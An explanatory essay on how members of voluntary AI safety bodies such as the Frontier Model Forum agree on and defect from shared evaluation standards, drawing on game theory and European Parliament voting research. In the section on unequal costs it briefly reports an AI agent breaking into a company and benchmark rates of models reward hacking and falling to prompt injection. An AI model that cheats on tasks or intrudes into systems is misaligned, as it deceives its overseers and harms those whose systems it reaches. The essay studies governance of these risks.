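# Cohesion and defection in voluntary AI safety bodies with shared evaluation standards

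## Voluntary safety bodies and why members want different standards

A voluntary safety body is an organisation or standing agreement that firms or states may join or leave freely and that sets or applies safety practices for its members. Developers of advanced AI models have joined several since 2023. Six of them fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on safety practices for the most capable models. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that five American developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, test their models before release. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that several have signed a White House accord on internal safety controls. Binding rules remain more limited. Tam's *United States* (November 2026) lists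 bills in Congress that would require independent audits and tests before release. None had yet become law, though California and a few other states have acted on their own.

A developer that tests carefully loses time to rivals that do not. A shared evaluation standard is a common rule for what to test, how to test it, what result counts as dangerous and what must follow. It would put every member under the same delay, but only if members keep to it. Members show cohesion when they act or vote the same way, for whatever reason, and a member defects when it departs from the group's agreed position. Because members can leave, whether they keep to the standard depends heavily on what each of them wants, and they want different things partly for reasons unrelated to how much they care about safety.

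### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it had these same six members (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of frontier AI safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues. It is funded by members' fees and does not lobby.

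According to the Frontier Model Forum's current website, its staff and its members' experts work in five streams. Three cover the misuse of models in biology, cyberattacks and the nuclear field. The fourth covers protecting models against theft and tampering, and the fifth covers "frontier frameworks", the documents in which a developer sets out how it will manage the most severe risks from its models.

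The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. First, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a firm can trail the leaders by some months and still qualify. Second, the firm must have a track record of safety, which means publicly acknowledging that such models pose public safety and societal risks, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, showing that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release, and supporting outside research and third-party evaluations. Third, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

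These conditions require a firm to have procedures, but they don't specify a test that a model must undergo, a score at which release must stop, or a penalty for a member whose reviews never delay anything. A developer qualifies if its review process could hold a model back, even if it never does. The Forum is also poorly placed to enforce stricter conditions. Its board consists of one senior employee from each member firm, most of them heads of policy, so rivals would have to judge a member whose own representative sits on the board. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its operating revenue was $3 million in fiscal year 2025, which is enough for working groups and publications but hardly enough to test every member's models.

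The closest thing to a mutual commitment is an information-sharing agreement that all the members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement lets firms share this information with legal protection, but each firm chooses what to share. California law, by contrast, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to the National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026).

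Members do seem to use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside it. This kind of cooperation is easy, since a firm that warns its rivals about a jailbreak gives up little and may get a warning back. The Forum did not say how much each member had shared, so an outsider cannot tell whether some member mostly receives. That would be free-riding, which means enjoying the safety or reputation that others' work produces without doing one's share. Sharing also has legal limits, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law.

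### The parts of an evaluation standard

The Forum's working group on biology has taken up all four parts of a standard for testing models: "threat models, evaluations, thresholds, and safeguards". The threat is the harm the standard guards against, such as a model helping someone with little training produce a dangerous virus.

The test checks whether a model could contribute to that harm. One candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with original photographs and micrographs to measure how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus work. The research group SecureBio built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages.

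The next parts of a standard are the threshold, which is the result at which a model counts as dangerous, and the required response, which might be extra safeguards, release to a few trusted users, or no release at all. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on a core threshold for biology, which it describes as the point where a model's capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". The "may" and the "and/or" allow members to respond differently even if they ask their models the same 322 questions and agree on what score is alarming. One member could add a filter and release on schedule while another holds its model back for three months, and each could fairly claim to follow the guidance.

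Even if members agreed on all four parts, they would still have to decide who sees the results. A Forum brief of March 2025 proposed three tiers, with some findings released to the public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept inside the firm. There are good reasons to keep information about how to make pathogens secret, but other members cannot check results that stay inside the firm.

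### Why the same standard costs members unequally

Suppose a body requires each member to run a test programme that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that earns $5 billion a year, but 10% for a firm that earns $50 million, which may be the difference between profit and loss. The smaller firm may object to the programme even if it fully accepts the argument for it. The larger firm may like the programme a little more than safety alone would justify, because it takes up a hundred times as large a share of a competitor's revenue.

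One remedy is to scale the burden to the size of the firm, as California does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. But according to the National Law Review, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full risk framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The $50 million firm in the example would escape those duties, though it would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. A voluntary body could do the same, but danger does not scale with revenue, and the members that bear the full burden would be the first to point this out. The problem is mild within the Forum for now because all six members earn far more than $50 million, but it would grow if the Forum admitted smaller developers.

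How developers release their models can divide members more sharply than size does. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines without those safeguards. Meserole made this point about openly released models that copy the abilities of stronger ones, noting that malicious users need not worry that safeguards will disrupt them. If a standard requires server-side safeguards after a dangerous test result, a closed developer has to build a filter, while an open developer has to find protection that survives inside the weights or give up the release.

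Members disagree about safety as well as expense, because open developers have a safety argument of their own. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, closed models blocked some of the analysis that the defenders needed, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Raj reported in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that Nvidia concluded defenders need open tools they control. A developer that accepts this argument will want a different required response from one that is mainly concerned about attackers. Preference divergence is the distance between what one member wants and what the rest want.

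Test results also divide developers. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Every model faced the same 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

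Suppose a body turned this benchmark into a standard and barred the release of any agent above a certain cheating rate. At a limit of 5%, the OpenAI model and both Anthropic models would pass immediately, while Google would have to cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate by more than 90%. At 1%, only GPT-6.2 Astra among these five would pass, and Anthropic would share Google's reason to oppose the limit. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying the target should be "very close to 0%", since agents have chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. That may well be right, but such a strict limit would also suit OpenAI best.

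Models rank differently on a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time when given up to 15 tries. Attacks succeeded in 64.7% of cases against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites these figures as a sign of how far performance depends on the type of test. The comparison is rough because Google's good and bad results come from different models, and Flash is its lighter, cheaper line. The figures show which benchmark Google would have a commercial interest in favoring, but not that it has argued for one over another.

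A milder case comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure of the facts, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic would therefore do better under a standard that counts false statements, and OpenAI under one that counts unhelpful refusals. Anthropic conceded that its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Yet Anthropic's tests also rated o3 as better aligned than Anthropic's own models, so a developer's internal tests do not always favour its own models.

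### Choosing a standard and keeping to it

Members of a voluntary safety body may disagree over which test to adopt, and they may be tempted to skip the test after everyone has adopted it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a standard table for each problem. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

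The first table describes the choice of a standard. Firm A's models rarely state falsehoods and firm B's rarely refuse to answer, so each firm prefers the test on which its own models do well.

| | B adopts the falsehood test | B adopts the refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the falsehood test | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts the refusal test | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to go out together but prefer different outings. Both developers prefer either common standard to none, but each gains most from a different one, so the conflict is distributional. Once they have settled on a test, neither gains by switching alone, so no one has to check that they comply. If both use the falsehood test and B alone switches, B's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

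The trouble comes earlier, while each firm waits for the other to give way. Suppose they choose at the same moment and A backs its favourite test with probability p. B can then expect 2p from accepting A's favourite and 3(1 − p) from backing its own. These are equal when p is 3/5, and by the same reasoning B also backs its own favourite with probability 3/5. Neither firm can then do better by changing its strategy. They choose the same test only 48% of the time, and each averages 1.2, less than the 2 that either could have had by conceding at the start.

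All this assumes that having no common standard is worth nothing. A developer with a respected test of its own may do well alone. If B could get 2.5 alone, it would rather have no common standard than accept A's test.

The second table is about whether the firms carry out the standard once it is settled. Skipping the test saves money and brings the release forward.

| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
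|---|---|---|
| A runs the test | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips the test | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. If B runs the test, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. A therefore skips in either case, and B does the same for the same reason, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. More discussion of which test is best would not change this, but a penalty of more than 1 point for skipping would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. The table covers a single round, and developers who expect to meet again have further reasons to run the test.

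The two problems are linked when a standard burdens some members more than others. Suppose the members choose a test that suits A, and running it leaves B 2 points worse off than the table shows. B then gets 1 when both firms comply, the same as when neither does. B no longer has a reason to want the agreement kept, and it would see a penalty for skipping the test as a tax for A's benefit.

### Forms of defection

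A member that dislikes a standard, or likes it but would rather not pay for it, has several ways out:

- It can block, staying inside the body and objecting to a proposal until the others weaken it or drop it.
- A developer can refuse to join in the first place, which spares it the cost of the standard while it still benefits from whatever safety the members produce.
- Dissatisfied firms can found a rival body with rules they like better, and even a newcomer with no hostile purpose, such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, gives members a second place to take a proposal.
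- A member can fail to comply, endorsing the standard in public while it skips, softens or postpones the tests, and this is the hardest form to detect when results stay inside the firm.
- It can leave, a formal withdrawal known as exit, which frees it from the standard in full view of the members that remain.

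## How cohesion is measured, and what the measures miss

Political scientists have mostly measured cohesion in parliaments, where members vote on hundreds of questions a year and clerks record many of the votes. The European Parliament resembles a voluntary safety body more than most parliaments do. Its party groups bring together national parties from many countries. Faas (2002) points out in *Why Do MEPs Defect?* that the national parties, rather than the groups, choose who stands for election. A group therefore has limited power over a member who votes against it.

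### Two indices

The American political scientist Stewart Rice introduced the most widely used measure in 1924. For one group on one vote, the Rice index is

|yes − no| / (yes + no)

It equals 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when the group splits evenly. Abstentions do not enter into it. Members of the European Parliament can put an abstention on record, so researchers there often use an agreement index instead:

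(largest bloc − half of all the others) / total

The largest bloc is whichever of yes, no and abstain has the most members. Suppose a group of 50 casts 40 yes votes, 5 no votes and 5 abstentions. Its Rice index is 35/45, or 0.78. Its agreement index is (40 − 5)/50, or 0.70, which is lower because abstentions count against the group.

The two scales also differ at the bottom. A group that splits 25 to 25 gets 0 on the Rice index but 0.25 on the agreement index, which reaches 0 only when the group splits evenly three ways. Comparing one body's Rice index with another's agreement index would therefore be a mistake.

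### Small bodies

If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum take a position, the agreement index can only be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. One dissenter lowers it to 0.75. The largest group in the European Parliament had 188 members in July 2025, according to Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026), in *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament*, and about 31 of them would have to rebel to lower the group's score to 0.75.

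Chance, by contrast, inflates small groups' scores. Desposato (2005), in *Correcting for Small Group Inflation of Roll-Call Cohesion Scores*, imagined legislators who each vote yes with probability 0.6, independently of one another. A very large group of them would have a Rice index close to 0.20, while a group of ten would average 0.29 and a group of three 0.52. (The paper prints 0.456 for three, which omits the case where all three vote no.) The members behave identically in every group, but a small group often produces a lopsided result by luck, and the index counts a lopsided vote in either direction as cohesion. Similarly, six firms that decided by tossing coins would average 0.48 on the agreement index, so a score of 0.5 from a body that size is little evidence of unity.

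Desposato's remedy is to compare the small group's score with the average score of all samples of the same size that could be drawn from the larger group. A party group that splits 30 to 20 has a Rice index of 0.20, but samples of six from it average 0.33, so 0.33 is the fair figure to compare with a six-member safety body's score.

### Agreement without discipline

Members may vote alike because they already agree. Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist who studies the US Congress, made this objection in a series of articles that Faas summarises. Legislators with similar views tend to join the same party, so they would often vote together even if the party had no influence over them. Other scholars had argued that parties are strong when their members agree with one another and disagree with the other side. Krehbiel answered that parties would then be strong "exactly when they are superfluous".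 He looks for discipline in cases where views vary widely within a party and overlap with another party's. If members still vote with their own party, their views alone cannot explain it, and discipline becomes a plausible explanation.

Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, also accept that the Rice index and similar measures rise both when parties work harder to influence votes and when members' preferences become more alike. To separate the two causes, researchers need evidence of what members want that doesn't come from the votes being studied. Krehbiel used the ratings that two American lobby groups give to legislators. Snyder and Groseclose used lopsided votes, on the theory that leaders don't pressure members when the result is certain. Hix surveyed members of the European Parliament, and Faas used experts' judgements of where national parties stand.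 None of these is perfect. Lobby groups base their ratings largely on votes, which may already reflect party pressure, and politicians can tailor their survey answers to whoever will read them.

For AI developers, the evidence could come from what each firm had published about its safety practices before talks began, and from test results that show how hard a proposal would be for it to meet. If OpenAI voted for a 5% limit on cheating in Gray Swan's tests, we would learn almost nothing about discipline, because its model already meets that limit. We would learn much more if Google voted for it, because its Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail.

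Krehbiel's objection matters less if the question is only whether developers are testing their models today, because six firms that test out of conviction protect the public as well as six that fear a penalty. Their motives matter when circumstances change, since a firm that agreed with a standard when complying was easy may stop agreeing once the test threatens a launch.

A no vote can also mislead. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (2026) finds that members of the majority party sometimes vote against bills they prefer to the status quo. A standard statistical model therefore places the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats, among the party's relative moderates, while a model that allows for protest votes places them at the party's liberal end. In a safety body, the tally would not distinguish a developer that rejects a standard as too weak from one that rejects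 it as too strict.

### Which votes are on record

Parliaments do not record every vote. Faas reports that around 2000 the European Parliament took about 15% of its votes by roll call, which records how each member voted. It normally voted by show of hands, but a party group or 32 members could request a roll call. They might do so to keep their own members in line, which would make recorded votes more united than the rest, or to advertise a position on a controversial matter, which could make recorded votes more divided.

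Researchers could check this after 2009, when the Parliament made roll calls mandatory on final legislative votes but still required members to request them on amendments. Yordanova and Mühlböck (2014), in *Tracing the selection bias in roll call votes*, compared final votes before and after the change, using amendments as a benchmark for anything else that had changed. Groups were more cohesive when roll calls were mandatory, so requested roll calls had made them look less united than they were. Yordanova and Mühlböck argue that this was mainly because members requested roll calls on more contentious votes. This fits a finding by Finke, which Papakostas and colleagues summarise, that less cohesive groups were more likely to request roll calls in the 2004–2009 term.

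Hix, Noury and Roland (2018), in *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, studied the same rule change and found no significant effect. In their July 2014 draft, average cohesion rose from 0.782 to 0.793 on final votes and from 0.760 to 0.788 on amendments. The gap between those two increases was small enough to be chance. They traced the disagreement to three of Yordanova and Mühlböck's choices: studying only the four main groups, pooling the groups' scores instead of averaging them, and using a different statistical model. Dropping any one of these made the effect insignificant, so Yordanova and Mühlböck's result looks fragile. The published version also reports no large differences for the main groups.

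The pandemic provided a broader test. From May 2020 to March 2022 members voted remotely, and the Parliament recorded nearly all votes so that members could check that their own had been counted correctly. In *If all votes were recorded*, Broniecki and Høyland report that 97.6% of votes were recorded in this period, against 44.5% in the rest of their data, which run to the end of 2023. Using final votes as the benchmark, they estimate that members' loyalty to their groups would be about 2 percentage points lower if the Parliament recorded every vote, the opposite of what Yordanova and Mühlböck found. They explain that leaders tend to tell members how to vote when they care enough to request a roll call, and otherwise leave them alone.

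The average may hide larger errors for particular groups. *When all votes were recorded* (2023), by the same authors, found that the Greens, the Left and the Socialists were less loyal during remote voting, while the centre-right group was more loyal. The comparison did not use final votes as a benchmark, so some of the difference may come from the pandemic itself.

None of these studies had data on how members voted when there was no roll call. Hix and colleagues knew of only one that did, by Hug, who obtained electronic records of both roll-call and other votes from Switzerland and found parties more cohesive on roll calls. The bias in parliaments seems modest on average, but its direction is unsettled.

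Selective records could distort measures of cohesion much more in a voluntary safety body than in a parliament. If a body publishes only the guidance that all its members have accepted, its record will show perfect cohesion even if members blocked three proposals for every one they adopted. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Broniecki and Høyland (2023) warn in *Requested or Required* that voting patterns can appear to change because a parliament has begun to record different votes. A safety body that started to publish its failed proposals would likewise appear more divided, even if its members disagreed no more than before.

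### What an average hides

Researchers usually average a group's cohesion scores over many votes. Cicchi (2017), in *The European Parliament's political groups*, argues that the high averages in the European Parliament may be a "statistical artefact", because a large majority of near-unanimous votes outweighs a substantial number of divisive ones.

An average agreement score can hide a split on an important vote. Suppose a group of 50 is unanimous on nine votes, then splits into 20 yes, 15 no and 15 abstentions on the tenth. Its agreement index is 1.0 for each of the first nine votes and 0.1 for the last, for an average of 0.91. Another group of 50 with three dissenters on every vote would have the same average. If the nine unanimous votes approved a reading list and a series of workshops, and the tenth would have required members to delay dangerous models, the first group split on the only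 vote that could have demanded a large sacrifice from its members.

An average cohesion score is still useful for comparing groups that face the same votes, since the easy votes raise every group's score. But it should come with the lowest scores and a description of what those votes were about. One could also give important votes more weight, if the weights are set before the result is known. Otherwise a body could decide afterwards that a vote that split it was minor.

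### Bodies that seldom vote

Many voluntary bodies use a consensus rule, which requires broad agreement and an effort to resolve objections. Members have usually settled their differences or dropped the proposal before any formal vote, so observers have to look for division outside the voting record.

An objection is the closest equivalent to a vote against a proposal. It helps to know both who objected and what changed as a result. If one member's objection changes a draft from saying that a developer "must" hold back a model to saying that it "may", all six members can accept the final text even though it has lost most of its force. Silence is harder to interpret, because a firm that dislikes a proposal may say nothing if it expects a rival to object first.

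Delay is another sign of poor cohesion, though a weak one by itself. A biology test may take two years because a member is stalling or because good questions are hard to write. Comparing the test with others of similar difficulty, and checking how long the draft waited for each member's comments, can help distinguish the two causes.

A measure of cohesion needs to distinguish abstention from absence. Papakostas and colleagues coded a yes as +1, a no as −1, and both abstention and absence as 0, and combined the members' votes into a group score. As they acknowledge, a score near 0 can mean either that a group tended to abstain or that it was split. The confusion is worse in a body with six members, because one absent firm is a sixth of the membership.

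A firm that agrees to only part of a text can sign some of its parts or enter a reservation, which is a statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Partial signatures and reservations are more informative than abstentions because they identify the provisions in dispute.

Compliance matters most, and the agreement index can measure it too. If six developers adopt a standard by consensus, their score is 1.0, and an observer who saw only the adoption would call the body unanimous. If one developer then declines to sign the section on delaying release, the split on that section is five to one and the score is 0.75. If that developer and one of the five signatories later release their next models early without the required test, four firms have followed the rule and two have not, so the score is 0.5.

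### Records an AI safety body would need

To make its cohesion measurable, a body would have to keep a register of its failures as well as its successes. Most entries are simple.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every proposal, with its date, successive drafts and outcome, including withdrawal | Counting blocked and weakened proposals, and measuring delay |
| Each member's written position before negotiation | Separating discipline from prior agreement |
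| Each member's final position, with its reasons, and with abstention, absence and silence entered separately | Calculating either index, and telling "too weak" from "too strict" |
| Signatures and reservations for each provision | Finding the provisions on which members divide |
| For each model: test date, result, threshold, response and release date | Comparing what members signed with what they did |

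Staff should open an entry in the register when a member makes a proposal. If they wait to see whether it succeeds, they recreate the selection problem. A firm may overstate its demands in a written position so that it has something to concede, but staff can check the position against the firm's earlier publications and test results.

The last row would be the hardest to fill, because developers do not publish all their results. An outside auditor could confirm that a firm ran the test before release and responded as the standard required, without publishing the result.

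Publishing members' positions could also change those positions. Hix and colleagues note that their method cannot show how transparency affects behaviour, because they only observed votes that were on record. A developer that knows its objections will be public might object for show, or raise its real objections privately by phone. A body could give the auditor the full register immediately and publish the names a year later. Developers could still object by phone, but this would be harder to hide if the auditor could also compare successive drafts and ask who requested each change.

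## Why divided groups vote together, and when they split

AI safety bodies have hardly any voting record, so the best evidence on coalitions whose members answer to someone outside the coalition comes from politics, especially the European Parliament. Voters in 27 countries elect its 720 members, almost all of whom sit in one of eight transnational party groups. In July 2025 Papakostas and colleagues counted 203 national parties in the chamber, 83 of which had a single member. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), contained 47 parties.

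Such groups seldom break up along national lines. Faas measured agreement among members of the Parliament who shared a group, a country or a national party between July 1999 and December 2000. If the scores are converted into shares, more than 90% of members in each of the four largest groups voted the same way on an average roll call. Among members from the same country, the share ranged from 68% for France to 82% for Germany. National parties were the most united, at more than 95%.

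### Members with two principals

Social scientists call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person or organisation they act for a principal. A member of the European Parliament has two principals, the party group and the national party, and each controls something the member wants.

Group leaders hand out committee seats, speaking time, leadership positions and the job of rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's report on a bill. The national party chooses the candidates and, in many countries, decides their order on the list. It also controls the way back into national politics, which many members hope to take. Faas argues that re-election comes first for most politicians, because losing the seat also means losing their posts and influence on policy. If so, the national party has more power over members than group leaders do, whenever it chooses to use it.

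Hix (2004), in *Electoral Institutions and Legislative Behavior*, turned this into a small model. A member's gain from voting yes is

G × E + P × N

A member votes yes if EG + NP is positive and no if it is negative. G is the group's instruction and P is the national party's, each equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no. E and N measure how severely the group and the national party, respectively, can punish a member who disobeys, and both lie between 0 and 1.

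Suppose the group wants a yes vote and the national party wants a no. If E is 0.3 and N is 0.6, the sum is −0.3 and the member votes no. If the member were popular enough to win the seat without the party's support, N might be only 0.2. The sum would then be +0.1, and the member would vote yes without any change of opinion.

The group also settles its position before each national party decides whether it disagrees strongly enough to issue its own voting instruction. Usually, national parties don't. Faas cites a survey by Tapio Raunio in which only about 40% of them gave their members voting instructions, at least on questions of fundamental importance. When national parties give no instructions, the group faces no competition, so it can achieve high average cohesion with fairly weak powers.

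The model also implies that national parties will rarely have to punish anyone, because members can foresee the penalty. Counting punishments would therefore greatly underestimate a party's power. Hix mentions one exception, Carole Tongue, a well-known British Labour member who allegedly refused to tone down criticism of the media owner Rupert Murdoch, then a new ally of Tony Blair. In 1999 Labour placed Tongue fifth on its London list and won four seats, so she was not re-elected.

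### What members do when their principals disagree

Hix tested the model on the 1,031 roll calls from July 1999 to June 2000. Excluding absences, members without a group and national parties with fewer than three members, Hix had data on 396,167 decisions by 526 members from 55 national parties. The table compares those decisions with the majority in each member's group and national party.

| | With the national party | Against the national party |
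|---|---|---|
| With the group | 85.6% | 1.0% |
| Against the group | 10.3% | 3.1% |

Members went against their group in 13.4% of decisions and against their national party in only 4.1%. When they sided with only one of the two, they chose the national party about 91% of the time.

That last figure somewhat overstates how closely members follow their national parties. Hix defined a party's position as how most of its own members in the Parliament voted, so in a delegation of three, at least two will usually be on the party's side by definition. The figures also don't distinguish between members who voted with their party under pressure from home and those who already agreed with it.

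Differences in election rules provide a better test, because they change the national party's power over a member without directly changing the member's opinions. In some countries party leaders choose the candidates and their order on the list, while in others local members choose them or voters can choose between candidates from the same party. Hix found that members whom the rules made most independent of their national leaders were over 30 percentage points less likely than the most dependent members to vote against their group, and roughly 20 points more likely to vote against their national party. These figures compare extremes, and since the average defection rate was 13.4%, the differences between typical members must be much smaller.

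Faas studied almost the same period with a different method. Faas analyzed 1,370 roll calls on 228 committee reports and counted a national delegation as defecting when its majority voted differently from the group's majority. Delegations defected more often when party leaders at home controlled the choice of candidates and when the party closely monitored its members in the Parliament. Faas found no effect from the voting system, and suggested that voters pay too little attention to the Parliament to reward or punish anyone for a vote there.

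Hix did find such an effect, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 396,167 decisions suggests, because voting systems differ only between countries and the data covered 14 countries. The evidence is stronger for control over the choice of candidates, which both studies found mattered.

They also agree that the further a national party stood from its group on the left–right scale, the more often its members defected. According to Hix, members who had spent more years in the Parliament were less likely to vote against their group and more likely to vote against their national party.

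The evidence on whether parties in national government defect more often is contradictory. Governments have a direct interest in European laws, because their ministers must approve most of them in the Council, the Union's other lawmaking chamber. Faas found that delegations from governing parties defected from their groups more often, but later studies reviewed in *The voting behaviour of national delegations in EU institutions* (Oh, 2024) found the opposite. In one of them, Monika Mühlböck found that when the group disagreed with the national party's ministers between 1999 and 2009, members from governing parties still voted with the group about 88% of the time.

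Pressure from a member's home government may increase loyalty to the group on some bills and reduce it on others. Once ministers have agreed a deal in the Council, they want their parties' members to vote for it. This makes those members more loyal when the group supports the deal, but leads them to defect when the group wants to reopen it.

### Which issues break a group

Roll calls show how members voted, but by then a group may have persuaded a reluctant delegation to go along. Costello and Thomson (2014), in *Bicameralism, nationality and party cohesion in the European Parliament*, therefore studied the positions held before bargaining began. They chose 16 high-profile proposals from 2004 and 2005 and conducted 115 interviews with officials and others close to the negotiations. The interviewees identified 39 points of controversy and, for each one, placed governments, groups and national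 delegations on a scale from 0 to 100.

One dispute concerned a law requiring companies to retain phone and internet records. Its critics wanted the authorities to use the records only against terrorism and organised crime, while its strongest supporters wanted to use them against all serious crimes. The EPP favoured the broader use, but its Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg delegations preferred a short list of crimes, which put them between their group and their own governments. The Liberal group favoured the short list, but its French and Italian delegations joined their governments in supporting the broader use.

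Across all 39 controversies, delegations disagreed with their group in 16% of 2,143 cases. They dissented 3% of the time when their home government agreed with the group and 20% of the time when it did not. A home government's disagreement with the group was therefore almost a precondition for a split, but usually not enough to cause one.

In those cases, a split was more likely when the issue mattered more to the home government and when that government was more isolated in the Council. Isolation was measured by the government's distance from the average position of all the governments. The estimated chance that a delegation would dissent rose from close to zero when its government cared little and had plenty of allies to above 40% when its government cared as much as possible and stood as far as possible from the rest.

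The effect of isolation helps to distinguish lobbying from prior agreement. If shared views were the whole explanation, it is hard to see why a government's lack of allies in the Council would matter in the Parliament. Lobbying would explain it, if governments that are losing in the Council turn to the Parliament for help. The evidence is indirect, because Costello and Thomson did not observe the lobbying, and they acknowledge that shared interests could account for some of their results.

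The groups were most divided over money. With other factors held constant, the odds of dissent were about 12 times as high in disputes over subsidies as in the comparison disputes, most of which were about how far to harmonise national laws. The study covered only 39 controversies, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the direction fits earlier findings that groups are least united on spending such as farm support.

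Delegations were also less likely to dissent when the rest of the Parliament was more united behind one position. Costello and Thomson reason that a delegation that openly disagrees then loses some goodwill in its group and has no chance of changing the result.

Opening positions could be compared with recorded votes for 18 of the 39 controversies. Delegations initially disagreed with their group in 197 cases, and in 89 of these (45%) they ended up voting with it. In the 895 cases where delegations initially agreed with their group, they voted against it in only 80, and almost half of those concerned the law on phone and internet records. The Socialist group had changed its position shortly before that vote and lost some of its delegations, so a member can break with its group by keeping its original position when the group changes.

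Oh examined final votes from September 2009 to June 2022 and asked why distance between a national party and its group only sometimes leads to defection. Members voted against their group on 2.9% of votes on economic and financial affairs, the lowest rate of 16 policy areas, and on 7.5% of environmental votes, the highest. Distance alone cannot explain this pattern, because members defected less on economic and financial affairs than on agriculture, even though national parties stood almost 12 times as far from their groups on economic and financial affairs. However, the parties gave agriculture more than twice as much attention in their election manifestos as they gave economic and financial affairs.

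In Oh's statistical analysis of six policy areas, distance between a national party and its European group increased defection on issues the party emphasised in its manifesto. On issues it said little about, members stayed with their group regardless of distance. Distance also led to more defection as the next European election approached, when national parties draw up their lists, but made no difference when the election was far off.

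Oh describes an earlier study by Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon that gives an example from the Parliament's first term. Germany's Social Democrats were about as far from their group on the environment as the Christian Democrats were from theirs on agriculture. Yet Social Democratic members defected on 22% of environmental votes, while Christian Democratic members defected on 2.6% of agricultural votes. Klüver and Spoon attributed this to the environment mattering much more to the Social Democrats than agriculture did to the Christian Democrats.

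Manifestos can't show whether parties pressed their members to defy their group, because a party that writes a lot about the environment probably also sends members who care about it and might defy the group anyway. The timing result is harder to explain this way, since members' convictions are unlikely to strengthen every five years just before an election.

### Power, size and diversity

If groups keep members voting together by controlling posts and outcomes, they should become more united as the European Parliament gains power, because they have more to control. Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland tested this in *Power to the Parties*, using every roll-call vote from 1979 to 2001. According to Papakostas and colleagues' summary, cohesion rose from the first elected Parliament to the fifth as the chamber's role in making laws expanded, even though the groups were becoming more diverse.

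This is surprising because greater diversity should have made the groups less cohesive. But the comparison covers only five parliamentary terms, and other things changed over those two decades, such as leaders gaining experience in working out compromises.

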